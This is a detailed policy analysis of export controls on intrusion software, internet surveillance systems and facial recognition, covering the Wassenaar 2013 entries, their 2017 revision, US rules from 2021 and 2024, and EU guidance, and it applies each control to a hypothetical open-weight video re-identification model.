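Companies were unsure as well. According to the security consultant James Gannon, the French exploit seller VUPEN decided that the entry covered its products and said it would sell only to approved agencies in approved countries.

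### How the technology entry went too far

In the Wassenaar lists, "technology" means specific information necessary for developing, producing or using a product. It can be a document, such as a manual or a design, or help from an expert. "Development" covers every stage before serial production, including design research and prototype testing. Entry 4.E.1.c therefore covered the information needed to create intrusion software such as the researcher's exploit.

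Under the 2013 controls, a researcher could send an exploit abroad without a licence, but she might need one to send a detailed explanation of how she had made it.

Two exemptions would help in some cases. Technology is free from control if it is "in the public domain", meaning that people can pass it on without restriction, so a researcher who finds a browser flaw could publish her explanation of it. Basic scientific research is also exempt, but only if it has no specific practical aim, and showing that one browser is unsafe probably has one. Neither exemption fits the usual way of reporting a serious flaw, which is to tell the software's maker privately so that it can repair the flaw before attackers learn of it. If the maker is abroad, the report could be a controlled export.

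The drafters did not want the 2013 technology entry to cover vulnerability reports. Officials had told Privacy International that it would not, but the text contained no exception for them. The American licensing agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, then read the entry broadly. Its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed that the entry include "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers and network-capable devices". Wassenaar members added an exception for vulnerability disclosure in 2017, after a campaign by security researchers.

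The definition of intrusion software could be broad because entries 4.A.5 and 4.D.4 controlled only the tools around it. But entry 4.E.1.c controlled technology for developing intrusion software itself, so the broad definition applied directly. Entry 4.E.1.a already covered technology for developing, producing or using the controlled servers and software. Without 4.E.1.c, notes on how an exploit works would normally have stayed outside the control.

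But 4.E.1.c also had a legitimate target in the consultants who help design spyware installations, such as the engineers who mapped networks in Oman and Turkmenistan before the equipment arrived. Anderson wanted officials to use the entry against them. A narrower entry would have had to cover them some other way.

### Internet surveillance systems

The French entry, 5.A.1.j, uses a long list of features instead of a broad definition. A system needs a licence under it only if it does all of the following on a "carrier class" network, such as a country's main internet backbone:

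1. analyses traffic at the application layer, where the content of emails, calls and web pages is found
2. extracts selected content and metadata, which is information about a message such as its sender and time
3. indexes what it has extracted

Its makers must also have specially designed it to do both of these:

4. search by "hard selectors", meaning data about an individual such as a name, email address, phone number or group affiliation
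5. map the relationships of a person or group

The entry excludes systems specially designed for marketing or for managing network quality. For example, an internet provider may inspect traffic to find out why video calls are failing. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement slides, the drafters included hard selectors to separate surveillance from this kind of work and from cyber defence.

The French official also states in the slides that the entry controls only unlawful interception, but the text has no such condition. A system that meets all the requirements needs a licence whether the buyer is a police force with court warrants or a dictator's intelligence service. Officials can judge lawfulness only when they consider the application.

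Equipment must have every listed feature to be controlled, so each feature narrows the control. The entry covers the Eagle system made by Amesys, the French supplier to Libya, and Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* says the control was always meant for this kind of system. It probably does not cover equipment from Blue Coat or Sandvine, which inspects traffic but does not map relationships. Anderson thinks it also does not cover the traffic analysis equipment of Qosmos, another French company. According to FIDH, a human rights federation, France's digital economy minister had named Qosmos as well as Amesys when she argued for the control.

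The Italian company Area planned a monitoring system in Syria that used Qosmos equipment to analyse traffic, software from the German company Utimaco to store the results, and Area's own MCR Studio to find relationships between people. Anderson thought that MCR Studio was the part most likely to need a licence. He doubted that the control entry would cover the installation without it.

American rules partly close this gap. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, an exporter needs a licence to send equipment abroad if it intends someone to combine that equipment with other equipment into a listed system. This helps only when the exporter knows about the larger project, and the developer of the example model does not know about it.

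### Trying the three drafting methods on the example model

The two 2013 entries use three methods that a drafter could copy for video: describing what a product does, controlling the system around it, and excluding products with an acceptable purpose. Public release would be an obstacle to all three. The Wassenaar lists do not control software in the public domain, which is why the 2013 entries did not cover open-source hacking tools such as Metasploit.

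**Function.** The table shows an invented control on video surveillance that copies the features of 5.A.1.j.

| Feature of the control | Example model as released | Integrator's police system |
|---|---|---|
| Works on a city's camera network | Depends on who runs it | Yes |
| Analyses what people do in the footage | Yes | Yes |
| Extracts clips, times and descriptions | Yes | Yes |
| Stores them in a searchable index | No | Yes |
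| Specially designed to search for named people | No | Yes |
| Specially designed to map who meets whom | No | Only if the integrator adds this |

The example model would easily fall outside the control, since it does much of the technical work but has no names, no index and no special design for surveillance. The finished police system might also fall outside it. Officers can identify everyone at a protest without mapping their relationships, so copying the relationship-mapping requirement would exempt a system that does exactly what the control should prevent.

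A drafter could shorten the list of conditions, but the control would then start to cover ordinary products. Software for football analysts follows people, indexes their movements and finds them by name. It may also map relationships, because analysts study which players pass to one another. It could meet every condition if the list did not require it to work on a city's cameras. So could a tool that war crimes investigators use to search for officers by name and work out who served with whom. Unlike the general-purpose model, the investigators' tool would be specially designed for searching and mapping people.

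Bratus and colleagues suggested a different functional test for spyware, based on permission. They would control software that sends out data it did not create, unless the data's creator or the computer's user or administrator has agreed. This separates spyware from a backup program quite well. It would not work for video, because the police usually own the cameras and can give permission. Requiring consent from the people in the footage would also fail, because it would restrict war crimes investigators, who rarely have the consent of the soldiers they are trying to identify.

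Copying the two-step design would leave the model uncontrolled and control the surrounding system that uses it. The integrator, who knows the customer, would have to obtain the licence. This is the most promising of the three methods for the example, if the integrator's country applies the control.

The method worked for spyware partly because a server like FinSpy Master has almost no other use. But the software that connects cameras, stores results and sends alerts could be nearly the same in a care home as in a police station. The clearest difference is the database of names and photographs, which the police supply themselves, so it is never exported.

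The drafter would also have to avoid repeating the mistake in 4.E.1.c. A control on technology for developing models that re-identify people could cover a developer's private advice to a foreign university on tracking football players, even if the model itself were not controlled.

A control could exempt products by purpose, for example those for sport, film and care. US officials used such exclusions again when they proposed controls on facial recognition in 2024. Anderson thought the marketing exclusion in 5.A.1.j was fairly safe from abuse because marketing equipment inserts advertisements and tracking code into web pages, whereas a surveillance system silently copies and keeps everything. An official could therefore check a seller's description against how the product works.

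The example model has no such difference to check, because the same weights can follow a midfielder across a pitch or a protester across a city. If the exemption depended on the developer's advertising, the example model would qualify, including the copy inside the police system. If the exemption covered only models specially designed for sport, film or care, the example model would not qualify because it is general-purpose, and the developer would need a licence to give it to a foreign football club.

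## What security researchers objected to and how the rules were rewritten

The 2013 entries became law only as each government adopted them. The EU copied the Wassenaar wording into its own list, and its version took effect on 31 December 2014. The American process is slower. Lichtenbaum, Addis and Hindin (2019), in *Cyber-Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*, describe a review by several departments, usually with a request for public comments, before the Bureau of Industry and Security changes its rules. The Bureau's 2015 request for comments set off a dispute that kept the entries out of American law for almost seven more years.

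### The American proposal

In the draft it published on 20 May 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security chose strict terms:

- Exporters would need a licence for every country except Canada.
- They could not use the usual exceptions for mass-market software and encryption products, which covered many commercial security tools.
- The Bureau would normally refuse a licence for anything that contained or supported a rootkit or a zero-day exploit, which takes advantage of a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.
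- It could demand the source code of the controlled functions.

The refusal policy was especially hard on penetration testers, because they use the same techniques as attackers. The Bureau did promise favourable review for American companies and their subsidiaries outside the most sensitive countries, for established business partners in allied countries, and for the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It also expected to issue broad licences to make up for the lost encryption exception. It would judge other applications case by case, taking human rights into account.

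The Bureau admitted it did not know what effect the rule would have. It asked companies how many more licences they would need and whether the rule would harm legitimate vulnerability research.

### The objections

Almost 300 comments arrived by the July deadline. Lichtenbaum and colleagues report that some commenters warned that the Bureau's broad reading of the technology entry would stop researchers from immediately telling foreign software makers about flaws. Others pointed out that the victim of an attack might need a licence to send an infected device to a forensic specialist abroad.

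A researcher might not know whether she was exporting anything. In a July 2015 letter, which SecurityWeek quotes, four members of Congress wrote that people often report flaws to anonymous email addresses set up for that purpose. The sender cannot tell who will read the message or what nationality they are.

Under the American "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. A security team in California could therefore need a licence to discuss an exploit with an Indian colleague in the same office. Harley Geiger, then policy director at the security company Rapid7, told SecurityWeek that a multinational might also need a licence to move penetration-testing software between its own subsidiaries. A bug bounty programme, which takes reports from people all over the world, would have to work out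 which export rules applied to each person.

The broadest objection was to the design of the controls. The drafters had left exploits and malware samples uncontrolled so that researchers could share them, but Bratus and colleagues argued that this no longer helped much, because researchers now make progress by automating their work and exchanging the tools that find flaws and generate exploits. The entries controlled those tools. Symantec and FireEye also complained that the definition covered ordinary security products, but this argument is weaker because it overlooks the evasion condition.

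### Replies from rights groups and drafters

Human rights groups united with industry in opposing the American draft, Hinck (2018) writes in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. Human Rights Watch, Access, the Center for Democracy and Technology and others filed a joint comment on it with Collin Anderson. The groups still wanted controls on companies like FinFisher. Anderson had argued that the Wassenaar text, read properly, did not cover exploits, so he largely blamed the Bureau's interpretation.

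The drafters gave a similar answer, and the British official's Wassenaar Arrangement slides listed bug bounty reports as uncontrolled. But a company that risks a penalty cannot rely on an official's slide, especially when another government has published a different interpretation of the rules. The Bureau tried to reassure exporters by answering 32 frequently asked questions, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said the answers caused more confusion than clarity.

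The critics had different interests. Martijn Grooten, a malware specialist, supported export controls on digital weapons in principle. In *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*, Grooten (2017) wrote that loud complaints from people who develop and sell offensive tools had overshadowed a bigger problem. The old wording could make it harder to report flaws and shut down botnets (networks of infected computers under an attacker's control). Rules that exempt this defensive work can still restrict the sale of offensive tools.

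### The return to Wassenaar

The Bureau dropped its draft after the comment period, and researchers expected a second version. Instead, on 1 March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker told industry representatives that the United States would not adopt the intrusion software entries and would ask Wassenaar members to delete them. Rapid7 (2016) also preferred deletion but drafted exceptions line by line in case the other members refused.

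Two outside experts joined the technical meetings from June 2016: Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a specialist in bug bounties, and Iain Mulholland, chief technology officer of the software company VMware.

Any change needed the consent of all members, then 41, and in December 2016 they rejected most of the American requests but accepted one. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) for that meeting shows that members amended the opening words of the hardware and software entries, 4.A.5 and 4.D.4. Moussouris told The Parallax, in *Uncertain future for Wassenaar ‘cyberweapons’ agreement under Trump*, that this was the clarification on "command and control". Hinck and the Bureau both date the change to 2017, but members agreed to it in December 2016.

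The exceptions for security work came in December 2017, as a second *Summary of Changes* (2017) confirms.

| Entry | 2013 wording | Revised wording | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.A.5 and 4.D.4 (equipment and software) | Made for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software | Made for generating, commanding and controlling, or delivering intrusion software | December 2016 |
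| 4.D.4 (software) | No exception for updates | Exempts software that only provides updates authorised by the system's owner or administrator, unless the result is intrusion software or a controlled tool | December 2017 |
| 4.E.1.a and 4.E.1.c (technology) | No exception for security work | Exempts vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response | December 2017 |

Members kept the definition of intrusion software and added definitions of two activities. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, to get it fixed. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it.

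Both definitions depend on who receives the information and why. A researcher can now send her notes on an exploit to the browser's maker without a licence, but she may need one to send the same notes to a consultant who designs spyware installations. The revised technology entry can therefore still apply to help given to spyware makers, which was its legitimate target. Members also added a note that governments may still check whether exporters comply.

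The next table applies the two versions to six cases, setting aside material that is already public.

| Case | 2013 text | Revised text |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher privately explains a flaw to a foreign software maker | Possible licence | No licence |
| A company sends its analysis of an attack to a foreign response team | Possible licence | No licence |
| An antivirus company exports a program that installs authorised updates | Unclear | No licence |
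| A researcher teaches a foreign colleague an exploit technique, with no particular flaw to fix | Possible licence | Possible licence |
| A defender sends a foreign colleague a botnet's captured control software | Possible licence | Possible licence |
| A spyware company sells its server and console to a foreign police force | Licence | Licence |

The exception for incident response covers only technology, not software, so botnet control software stays under 4.D.4 even when the sender is trying to shut the botnet down. The rewritten rules also did little to address the researchers' complaint about sharing tools.

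The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) called the revisions "a few minor changes in wording", but they removed the licence risk from the two cases that worried defenders most, and spyware companies gained almost nothing. In The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*, Moussouris called the result a victory "not of perfection, but of progress".

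### The American rule of 2021

The October 2018 update of the US control list still left out both the intrusion software controls and the French entry on internet surveillance systems. The French entry had attracted far fewer comments in 2015, but the Bureau had proposed them together, so researchers' objections to the intrusion software controls delayed both. American companies could therefore export internet surveillance systems without this particular licence requirement until 2022.

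The new rule, *Information Security Controls* (2021), appeared in the Federal Register on 21 October 2021 and uses the revised Wassenaar wording. The Bureau dropped the "regional stability" ground for control, to which it had attached its policy of refusing licences for rootkits and zero-day exploits. Most importantly, it created a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets exporters who meet its conditions send controlled items without applying for a licence.

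The exporter checks the destination, the recipient and the expected use:

1. ACE does not cover countries under the strictest American controls, such as Iran and Cuba.
2. It generally does not cover government recipients in "Country Group D", a wider set of countries that raise security or weapons concerns. Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan are in this group, but exporters may send certain items to their police, courts or national incident response teams to deal with attacks.
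3. It does not cover private recipients in two parts of that group, which include China and Russia, unless the recipient is a bank, insurer, medical institution or American subsidiary, or the purpose is vulnerability disclosure or incident response. The allowance for subsidiaries and the others does not extend to internet surveillance systems.
4. It never applies if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to affect a computer system or its data without permission from the system's owner, operator or administrator.

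The rewritten rules treat most of the cases from 2015 differently. Geiger's multinational can send testing software to its subsidiaries in Germany or Shanghai, as long as neither counts as a government body. A company in California can discuss an exploit with a Chinese engineer on its staff, because the restriction on private recipients does not apply to deemed exports, but it would need a licence if the engineer were acting for the Chinese government. The defender can send botnet software to a private colleague in most countries, and to one in China if the purpose is incident response.

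The permission test separates penetration testers, whose clients have agreed to the attack, from sellers of spyware such as FinSpy, which infects phones without their owners' consent. A company that sells spyware to police in a friendly country will usually know that the owners have not agreed, so it cannot use ACE for the sale. In 2014, Bratus and colleagues had proposed a control based on permission.

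Lawyers and officials disagreed about how useful the exception, ACE, would be. DLA Piper warned in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) that ACE is "highly fact-specific", which would limit it to a narrow set of exports. The Bureau estimated that about 1,010 shipments a year under the new entries would qualify and only 50 would need a licence. It had no data on these items, so it based the estimate on assumed shares of all American computing and telecommunications exports.

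Adding 120 shipments under older entries, the Bureau expected 170 new applications a year, with a total paperwork cost of $2,520:

170 applications × 29.6 minutes ≈ 84 hours, at $30 an hour

This figure counts only the time needed to fill in the forms. A company also has to work out whether each item is controlled and who its recipients work for, which can take far longer. One commenter called the figure a gross underestimate, but no commenter supplied a better one.

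The new rule drew only 12 comments, probably because its exceptions had met most of the earlier objections, though the comment period was also shorter. One company warned that it would have to check whether bug bounty hunters worked for a government before talking to them. In the final rule (Federal Register, 2022), the Bureau agreed that exporters would sometimes have to check, but kept the requirement because governments could otherwise obtain the tools through intermediaries. It also refused to widen the definitions of vulnerability disclosure and incident response, saying that much of the research that commenters mentioned was not controlled.

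The final rule, which updated controls in force since 7 March 2022, also closed a loophole that would have let an exporter add encryption to a hacking tool and ship it under the older exception for encryption products. That exception had no permission test, so the Bureau added the same test to it.

### Evidence of harm

The best-documented harm was to Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest in Tokyo where researchers break into phones in front of the organisers. Hewlett-Packard's Zero Day Initiative sponsored the contest, bought the flaws contestants demonstrated, and immediately passed the details to the phone and software makers. It pulled out in 2015, blaming the difficulty of obtaining licences in real time.

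Jewel Timpe, a senior manager at HP, told Threatpost that there was "no clear path to do that easily and quickly". She described the withdrawal as a business and legal risk decision, so HP had not been refused a licence. The contest's organiser, Dragos Ruiu, said HP had spent about a million dollars on legal advice, but Timpe would not confirm the figure. In a mailing-list message, *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*, Ruiu (2015) called the contest the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording, announced that it would go ahead without HP and asked for other sponsors.

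National implementation made a difference. Canada and Japan had adopted the same international text, but HP withdrew its sponsorship only in Japan. Earlier that year, it had sponsored the main Pwn2Own contest in Vancouver, although the organisers had warned entrants that exploits were export-controlled and advised them to consult lawyers, according to Help Net Security's *Pwn2Own 2015*. Timpe and Ruiu both found Canada's version of the rules much clearer than Japan's.

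The damage to the Tokyo contest was temporary. Gorenc (2017), in *Mobile Pwn2Own 2017 Returns to Tokyo*, announced that the Zero Day Initiative would hold the contest there in November 2017, with more than $500,000 in prizes. The contest came a month before Wassenaar members agreed to exempt vulnerability disclosure, so the exemption cannot explain the return. Trend Micro, which owned the Initiative by then, may have judged the legal risk differently from the previous owner.

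Other evidence is thinner. The Parallax mentions a British student who gave up his research because of the rules, but gives no details. Erka Koivunen, an adviser at the Finnish security company F-Secure, worried that researchers might stop collaborating or publishing, but told SecurityWeek that he could not say whether the fear was justified. By then, his company had worked under the EU's version of the rules for about two years.

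Many of the most serious harms that researchers described were predictions. Moussouris wrote in The Hill that licensing paperwork could have delayed the response to the WannaCry worm, which struck in May 2017, before the exemptions existed, by days or weeks. According to the same article, every member except the United States had already adopted the 2013 controls, so defenders in most of these countries worked under the wording she criticised. She does not name a case in which a licence delayed them.

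This makes it unlikely that the 2013 text seriously obstructed incident response, but it does not show the text was harmless. Officials in many countries may have read the technology entry narrowly, as its drafters did, or simply not enforced it against researchers. The American proposal combined a broad reading with strict licensing terms, so it could have done much more damage. Projects that people never started are also hard to count. The evidence suggests that unclear wording deterred some people and cost companies money, but that the worst predictions did not come true in countries that applied the rules.

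### Exemptions for work on video models

Some people who work on video models are in the same position as the security researchers were. Academic vision labs train and compare re-identification models, often with foreign students. Accessibility developers build tools that describe scenes to blind users. Auditors test surveillance systems for mistakes, such as flagging innocent people, and may need the same models and techniques as the systems' builders.

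None of them needs an American licence to download the example model, because its weights are public. They would need exemptions if a control covered unpublished versions, private technical help or adapted models shared between two labs, or if a government extended controls to public weights. Drafters could write these exemptions before adopting such a control.

An exemption for auditors could start from the 2017 definition of vulnerability disclosure. It could cover information about a system's errors that is sent to the people responsible for correcting them. But the police force or its supplier may not want to correct them, and an auditor often needs to report to a court, a regulator, a journalist or someone the system wrongly identified. Unless the exemption also named these recipients, it would protect only reports to the organisations under investigation.

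The permission test in ACE would be a poor model here, because the police can authorise the use of their own cameras. An independent auditor who probed the system without their consent would fail the test.

Vision labs need an exemption for collaboration that isn't aimed at fixing a particular error. The 2017 text did not give security researchers one. The usual exemption for basic research is too narrow, since re-identification has obvious practical uses. A drafter could copy ACE's treatment of deemed exports, which would let a lab share an unpublished model with a foreign student unless the student was acting for a listed government. Labs would still have to check affiliations, and some might avoid students from certain countries to avoid the checks.

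An accessibility exemption could allow tools to recognise only a limited number of people whom the user has added, and exclude tools that import a database or search footage from many cameras. Software that describes a room needs no stored set of known people, and software that recognises a blind user's friends needs only a small set that the user has built. These restrictions are easier to check than a developer's statement of purpose. However, they would protect little if buyers could remove them from the software, just as exporters could have added encryption to a hacking tool to escape the permission test.

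War crimes investigators fit none of these exemptions, because they search large collections of footage for named people. A government could exempt them by listing trusted types of recipient, as ACE does for banks and medical institutions. The list would have to cover small organisations as well as international courts, and officials would need a way to add recipients quickly when a conflict begins.

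These exemptions would not help the integrator in the example, because it is building a system for a police force and so would count as a government recipient under ACE's definition. A developer who sent it an unpublished model would have to ask about its customers and, in many countries, apply for a licence. If the model were public, the integrator could download it without anyone asking about its customers.

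Governments would also need to consult the people affected early. Ruohonen and Kimppa note that Wassenaar members adopted the 2013 amendments without extensive public discussion. The Bureau asked useful questions in 2015, but by then changing the text required the consent of 41 governments, and the revision took until the end of 2017. Officials drafting a control on video models could ask labs, accessibility developers and auditors the same questions before taking a proposal to Wassenaar.

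## Attempts to control facial recognition and image-analysis software

In 2020, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted an export control on software that analyzes satellite and aerial images. The control appears to have lapsed three years later. In 2024, BIS proposed a control on facial recognition but never adopted it. The EU's control list has no entry for facial recognition, but the EU's catch-all control on cyber-surveillance items can cover some systems that use it.

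### The 2020 control on satellite and aerial imagery

Entry 0D521 took effect on 6 January 2020. According to BIS's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada. The entry covered software specially designed for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model widely used to recognise images, to analyse geospatial imagery (pictures of the Earth's surface, usually from above). The software also had to do all of the following:

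1. give the user a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, to produce positive and negative samples
2. make the positive samples more alike by adjusting their scale, colour and rotation
3. train the network on the samples to detect the object
4. find the object in other imagery by matching its rotational pattern

For example, an analyst who wants to find trucks at military depots marks some trucks in a few images, along with some objects that are not trucks. The software rotates the marked trucks to face the same way, trains the network on them, and then finds trucks in other images whichever way they are parked.

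Because software had to meet all four conditions, a small design choice could take it outside the entry. A program that used typed commands instead of a graphical interface did not need this licence. A network already trained to detect trucks did not need it either, since the entry covered only the software for training one. The entry's wording is so specific that it may describe a single product.

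BIS put the entry in the 0Y521 series, a temporary category for items it wants to control before finding a permanent place for them. A control in this series lasts one year, but BIS can extend it twice if the United States has asked an international regime to adopt it. The United States made its proposal to Wassenaar within the first year, but members did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic. Their talks in 2021 were too limited to settle the matter, according to BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), which extended the control to January 2023.

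Any later extension would have required a decision by the Under Secretary for Industry and Security and a notice in the Federal Register. A June 2026 copy of the table of temporary controls, CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, shows no amendment after January 2022 and still lists 6 January 2023 as the date when the software becomes EAR99. This category covers items subject to American export rules but not on the control list, and exporters can send them to most customers without a licence.

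Even if BIS had renewed the entry, it would cover little of today's software. Many newer vision models use transformers instead of convolutional neural networks. A model like SAM 3 can find objects from a typed phrase, so the analyst no longer has to train a model.

### The 2024 proposal on facial recognition

In July 2024, BIS proposed controls on facial recognition to protect human rights. BIS argued that governments could now use the technology to track people in countless images, which had once taken thousands of hours of work by hand. It planned to use three existing entries:

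- **3A981**, which already covers polygraphs and automated fingerprint systems, would also cover facial recognition systems.
- **3D980** would cover software specially designed for developing, producing or using those systems. It would also cover programs made specifically to analyse and match "voice, fingerprints, or facial features for facial recognition".
- **3E980** would cover the related technology.

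The second part of 3D980 is badly worded, since fingerprint matching is not used to recognise faces. BIS probably meant to control all three kinds of matching.

According to BIS's guidance, *Fingerprint Analysis Equipment*, 3A981 is aimed at complete systems that police use to search databases of up to millions of fingerprints. The proposal would have gone further for faces by covering matching software sold separately, under 3D980.

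The exclusions depended on what the product did with a face. Detection only establishes that a person is present. Authentication checks that someone is who they claim to be, as when a phone compares a face with its owner's. Identification searches a gallery of many people for a match. BIS excluded detection and authentication from 3A981, along with items that give individuals access to personal devices or facilities, so a face scanner on an office door would not have needed a licence.

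The software exclusion covered only programs "solely" for detection or for authentication to allow such access. A program that counted a shop's customers would have qualified, but one that also recognised known shoplifters would not.

BIS described its target as systems specially designed for "mass-surveillance and crowd scanning" and called the controls "narrowly tailored", but neither entry was limited to such systems. As written, 3A981 would have covered a system that an archive used to find a politician in old photographs. An exporter could have cited BIS's explanation, but, as with the intrusion software entries, the explanation would have offered little protection because the legal text was broader.

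Exporters would have needed a licence for most countries outside NATO, but not for Australia, Japan or New Zealand. BIS generally considers applications for crime-control items favourably, case by case, unless there is civil disorder in the area or a risk that someone will use the items to violate human rights.

### Police forces as customers

The proposal also included a user control on "foreign-security end users". BIS defined these as bodies with the authority to arrest, detain, monitor, search or use force, from national ministries to municipal police, and organisations that perform such functions for them, such as private prisons and data centres. The definition excluded civilian ambulance, fire and rescue services.

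An exporter would have needed a licence to knowingly send any item on the American control list to such a user in Country Group D:5 (countries under an American arms embargo) or E (state sponsors of terrorism and countries under a unilateral American embargo). BIS could also have added security bodies from any country to the Entity List under "footnote 8", and the same licence requirement would have applied to them.

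The user control covered even ordinary items, such as networking equipment, if they were on the control list. But it did not automatically cover EAR99 items, which are not on the list, even when the exporter knew that the customer was a secret police force. To control those, BIS would have had to notify exporters that a particular sale or customer required a licence.

A third part of the proposal would have required US persons (such as citizens, permanent residents and American companies) to get a licence to support any security body marked with footnote 8. American rules already restrict the help US persons can give to some programmes, such as those for weapons of mass destruction, even if they supply no American product. In December 2022, Congress allowed BIS to extend such rules to foreign security services.

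For freely available software, the controls on assistance by Americans could have mattered more than the item controls. BIS might have no power over a program that anyone can download, but it could still have required an American engineer to get a licence before helping a listed police force install it.

A separate BIS proposal, *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), dealt with military and intelligence customers. According to BIS, it would have applied to all items subject to American export rules, including EAR99 items, when sent to intelligence agencies in more than 40 countries.

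### Industry and the rights groups

In July 2020, BIS asked for views on controlling surveillance technology and received 22 comments. Eleven supported controls on uses and users instead of new entries on the control list. Exporters said that many of the products were widespread and had many uses, so a list could not easily single out the harmful ones. They also warned that entries would quickly become obsolete, as the entry 0D521 soon did.

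Some commenters worried about particular products, such as the systems the car industry was developing to recognise a driver's face and unlock and start the car, and the facial recognition that airports were using for public safety. In 2024 BIS said that its controls would not apply to systems that merely restrict access to cars. However, the entries mentioned only "personal devices or facilities", so a car maker would have had to rely on the more general exclusion for authentication.

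Airport facial recognition gates would have been harder to classify. A gate that compares a traveller's face with their own passport performs authentication. Searching the whole passenger list is identification, but a gate that does this might have qualified as a way of giving people access to a facility. A company selling both types would have needed legal advice, even though the gates look identical to travellers.

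Ten rights groups took the opposite position in a joint letter published by Human Rights Watch (2024), supporting the proposal but wanting it to go further. One example they gave was Yulia Zhivtsova, an English teacher in Russia. Police detained her on a metro platform after matching her face to a picture taken at an anti-war protest a month earlier. Another protest was happening that day, but she had not planned to attend it.

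The groups asked BIS to extend the user control from D:5 to nearly all of Country Group D. They pointed to Kyrgyzstan, where a police command centre was expanding its use of facial recognition. The country had also signed a data-sharing agreement with Russia that could help Russian officials find anti-war activists and people who had fled military service. Kyrgyzstan is not in D:5, so the user control would not have covered its police unless BIS had listed them individually.

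The groups also asked for a new entry on "remote biometric identification", which they defined as the use of machine learning to "identify or distinguish a person from a larger set of individuals". The identification could rely on eyes, gait, voice, personal appearance or other features. In one of their examples, a government compares a person's walk with recordings of people leaving a protest or religious ceremony.

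This request comes closest to describing what an open-weight video model can do. The word "distinguish" would cover re-identification as well as identification by name. It would also cover a program that follows one footballer through a match, because that program distinguishes a person from a larger group by appearance. The groups were concerned with uses that enable mass surveillance, so a workable entry would have to define those uses precisely enough to exclude the football program, and their letter did not propose such a definition.

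The groups also asked for anonymised licensing figures on specific items, with some data every six months. BIS's most recent country reports used figures from 2022 and often grouped licences so broadly that readers could not tell how many were for facial recognition.

### What became of the American proposal

BIS had not adopted the facial recognition proposal by December 2026, and it probably withdrew it in 2025. In late 2024, the agency's agenda still listed a proposal on crime controls and human rights, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of the next agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists a proposal to add and remove crime-control items as withdrawn. The summary gives no rule number, but the firm had used almost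 the same words to describe a proposal due in July 2024, the month BIS published the facial recognition proposal.

The proposal on military and intelligence customers has lasted longer. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* lists it as still pending in the 2026 agenda but mentions no rule on facial recognition or crime control. The proposal could restrict sales to a domestic intelligence agency if BIS adopts it, but probably not to ordinary police.

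An American company can therefore sell a facial recognition system to most foreign police forces without a licence for that technology. It may still need a licence if other parts of the system are controlled or the customer is on the Entity List.

### What counts as "covert" in EU law

The EU can control a facial recognition system without a specific control-list entry, because its Article 5 licence duty can apply to any cyber-surveillance item linked to intended repression or other serious abuses. To qualify as a cyber-surveillance item, the system must be specially designed for covert surveillance and must work "by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems".

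The EU's guidelines of October 2024 apply this definition to several kinds of product:

| Product | Position in the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Facial and emotion recognition | Not automatically covered, because it has other uses such as authentication. Software that can monitor or analyse stored video might be covered if its makers specially designed it for covert surveillance. |
| Location tracking | A possible cyber-surveillance technology, since police and intelligence agencies use it to follow suspects. Companies also use it, for example to study movement in shopping streets. |
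| Video cameras in public places | Not covered, because they do not collect data from information and telecommunication systems. |
| Cameras combined with artificial intelligence or big-data tools | The system as a whole might be covered. |

A product's classification can change when someone connects it to other products. A street camera alone does not meet the definition, but a network that stores the footage and searches it for faces may.

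The guidelines treat surveillance as covert when the person cannot readily notice it, and so cannot avoid it or change their behaviour. They add that surveillance in public can be covert, even where people can see the cameras or a sign, if someone uses the data for purposes that the people affected do not know about. For example, a passer-by may read a sign saying that cameras prevent theft without knowing that the police are comparing her face with a list of activists.

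This reading keeps the definition useful for facial recognition, but it makes "covert" depend partly on what the operator tells the public. The same system could be covert in one city and open in another that announced exactly how it worked, and an exporter may not know which kind of city it is selling to. BIS avoided the problem in 2024 by dropping the distinction, because it no longer saw an effective difference between systems that need a person's permission and those that work secretly.

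The term "specially designed" is a bigger obstacle to controlling this software. Under the guidelines, a product meets this test if its makers developed it mainly for covert surveillance, even if it has other uses. Spyware easily meets it. A face-matching algorithm developed for border kiosks probably does not, even if a police force later connects it to hidden cameras. A company that sells one general product to airports, shops and police therefore has a better argument against needing a licence than a company that sells only to police, even if the two products work equally well.

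The guidelines are recommendations, so national authorities can interpret the definition differently.

### Classifying the example model

The table shows whether each text describes the example model alone and the integrator's finished police system, leaving aside the exemptions for public material.

| Text | Example model alone | Integrator's finished system |
|---|---|---|
| US entry 0D521, adopted in 2020 | No. It is not software for training networks on geospatial imagery. | No, for the same reason |
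| US entries 3A981 and 3D980, proposed in 2024 | Probably not. It was not specially designed to match faces. | Yes. It identifies people by searching a database of faces. |
| US control on security forces, proposed in 2024 | No, unless BIS notified the developer. The model is not on the control list. | Yes, if the police were in Group D:5 or E or had the footnote 8 mark |
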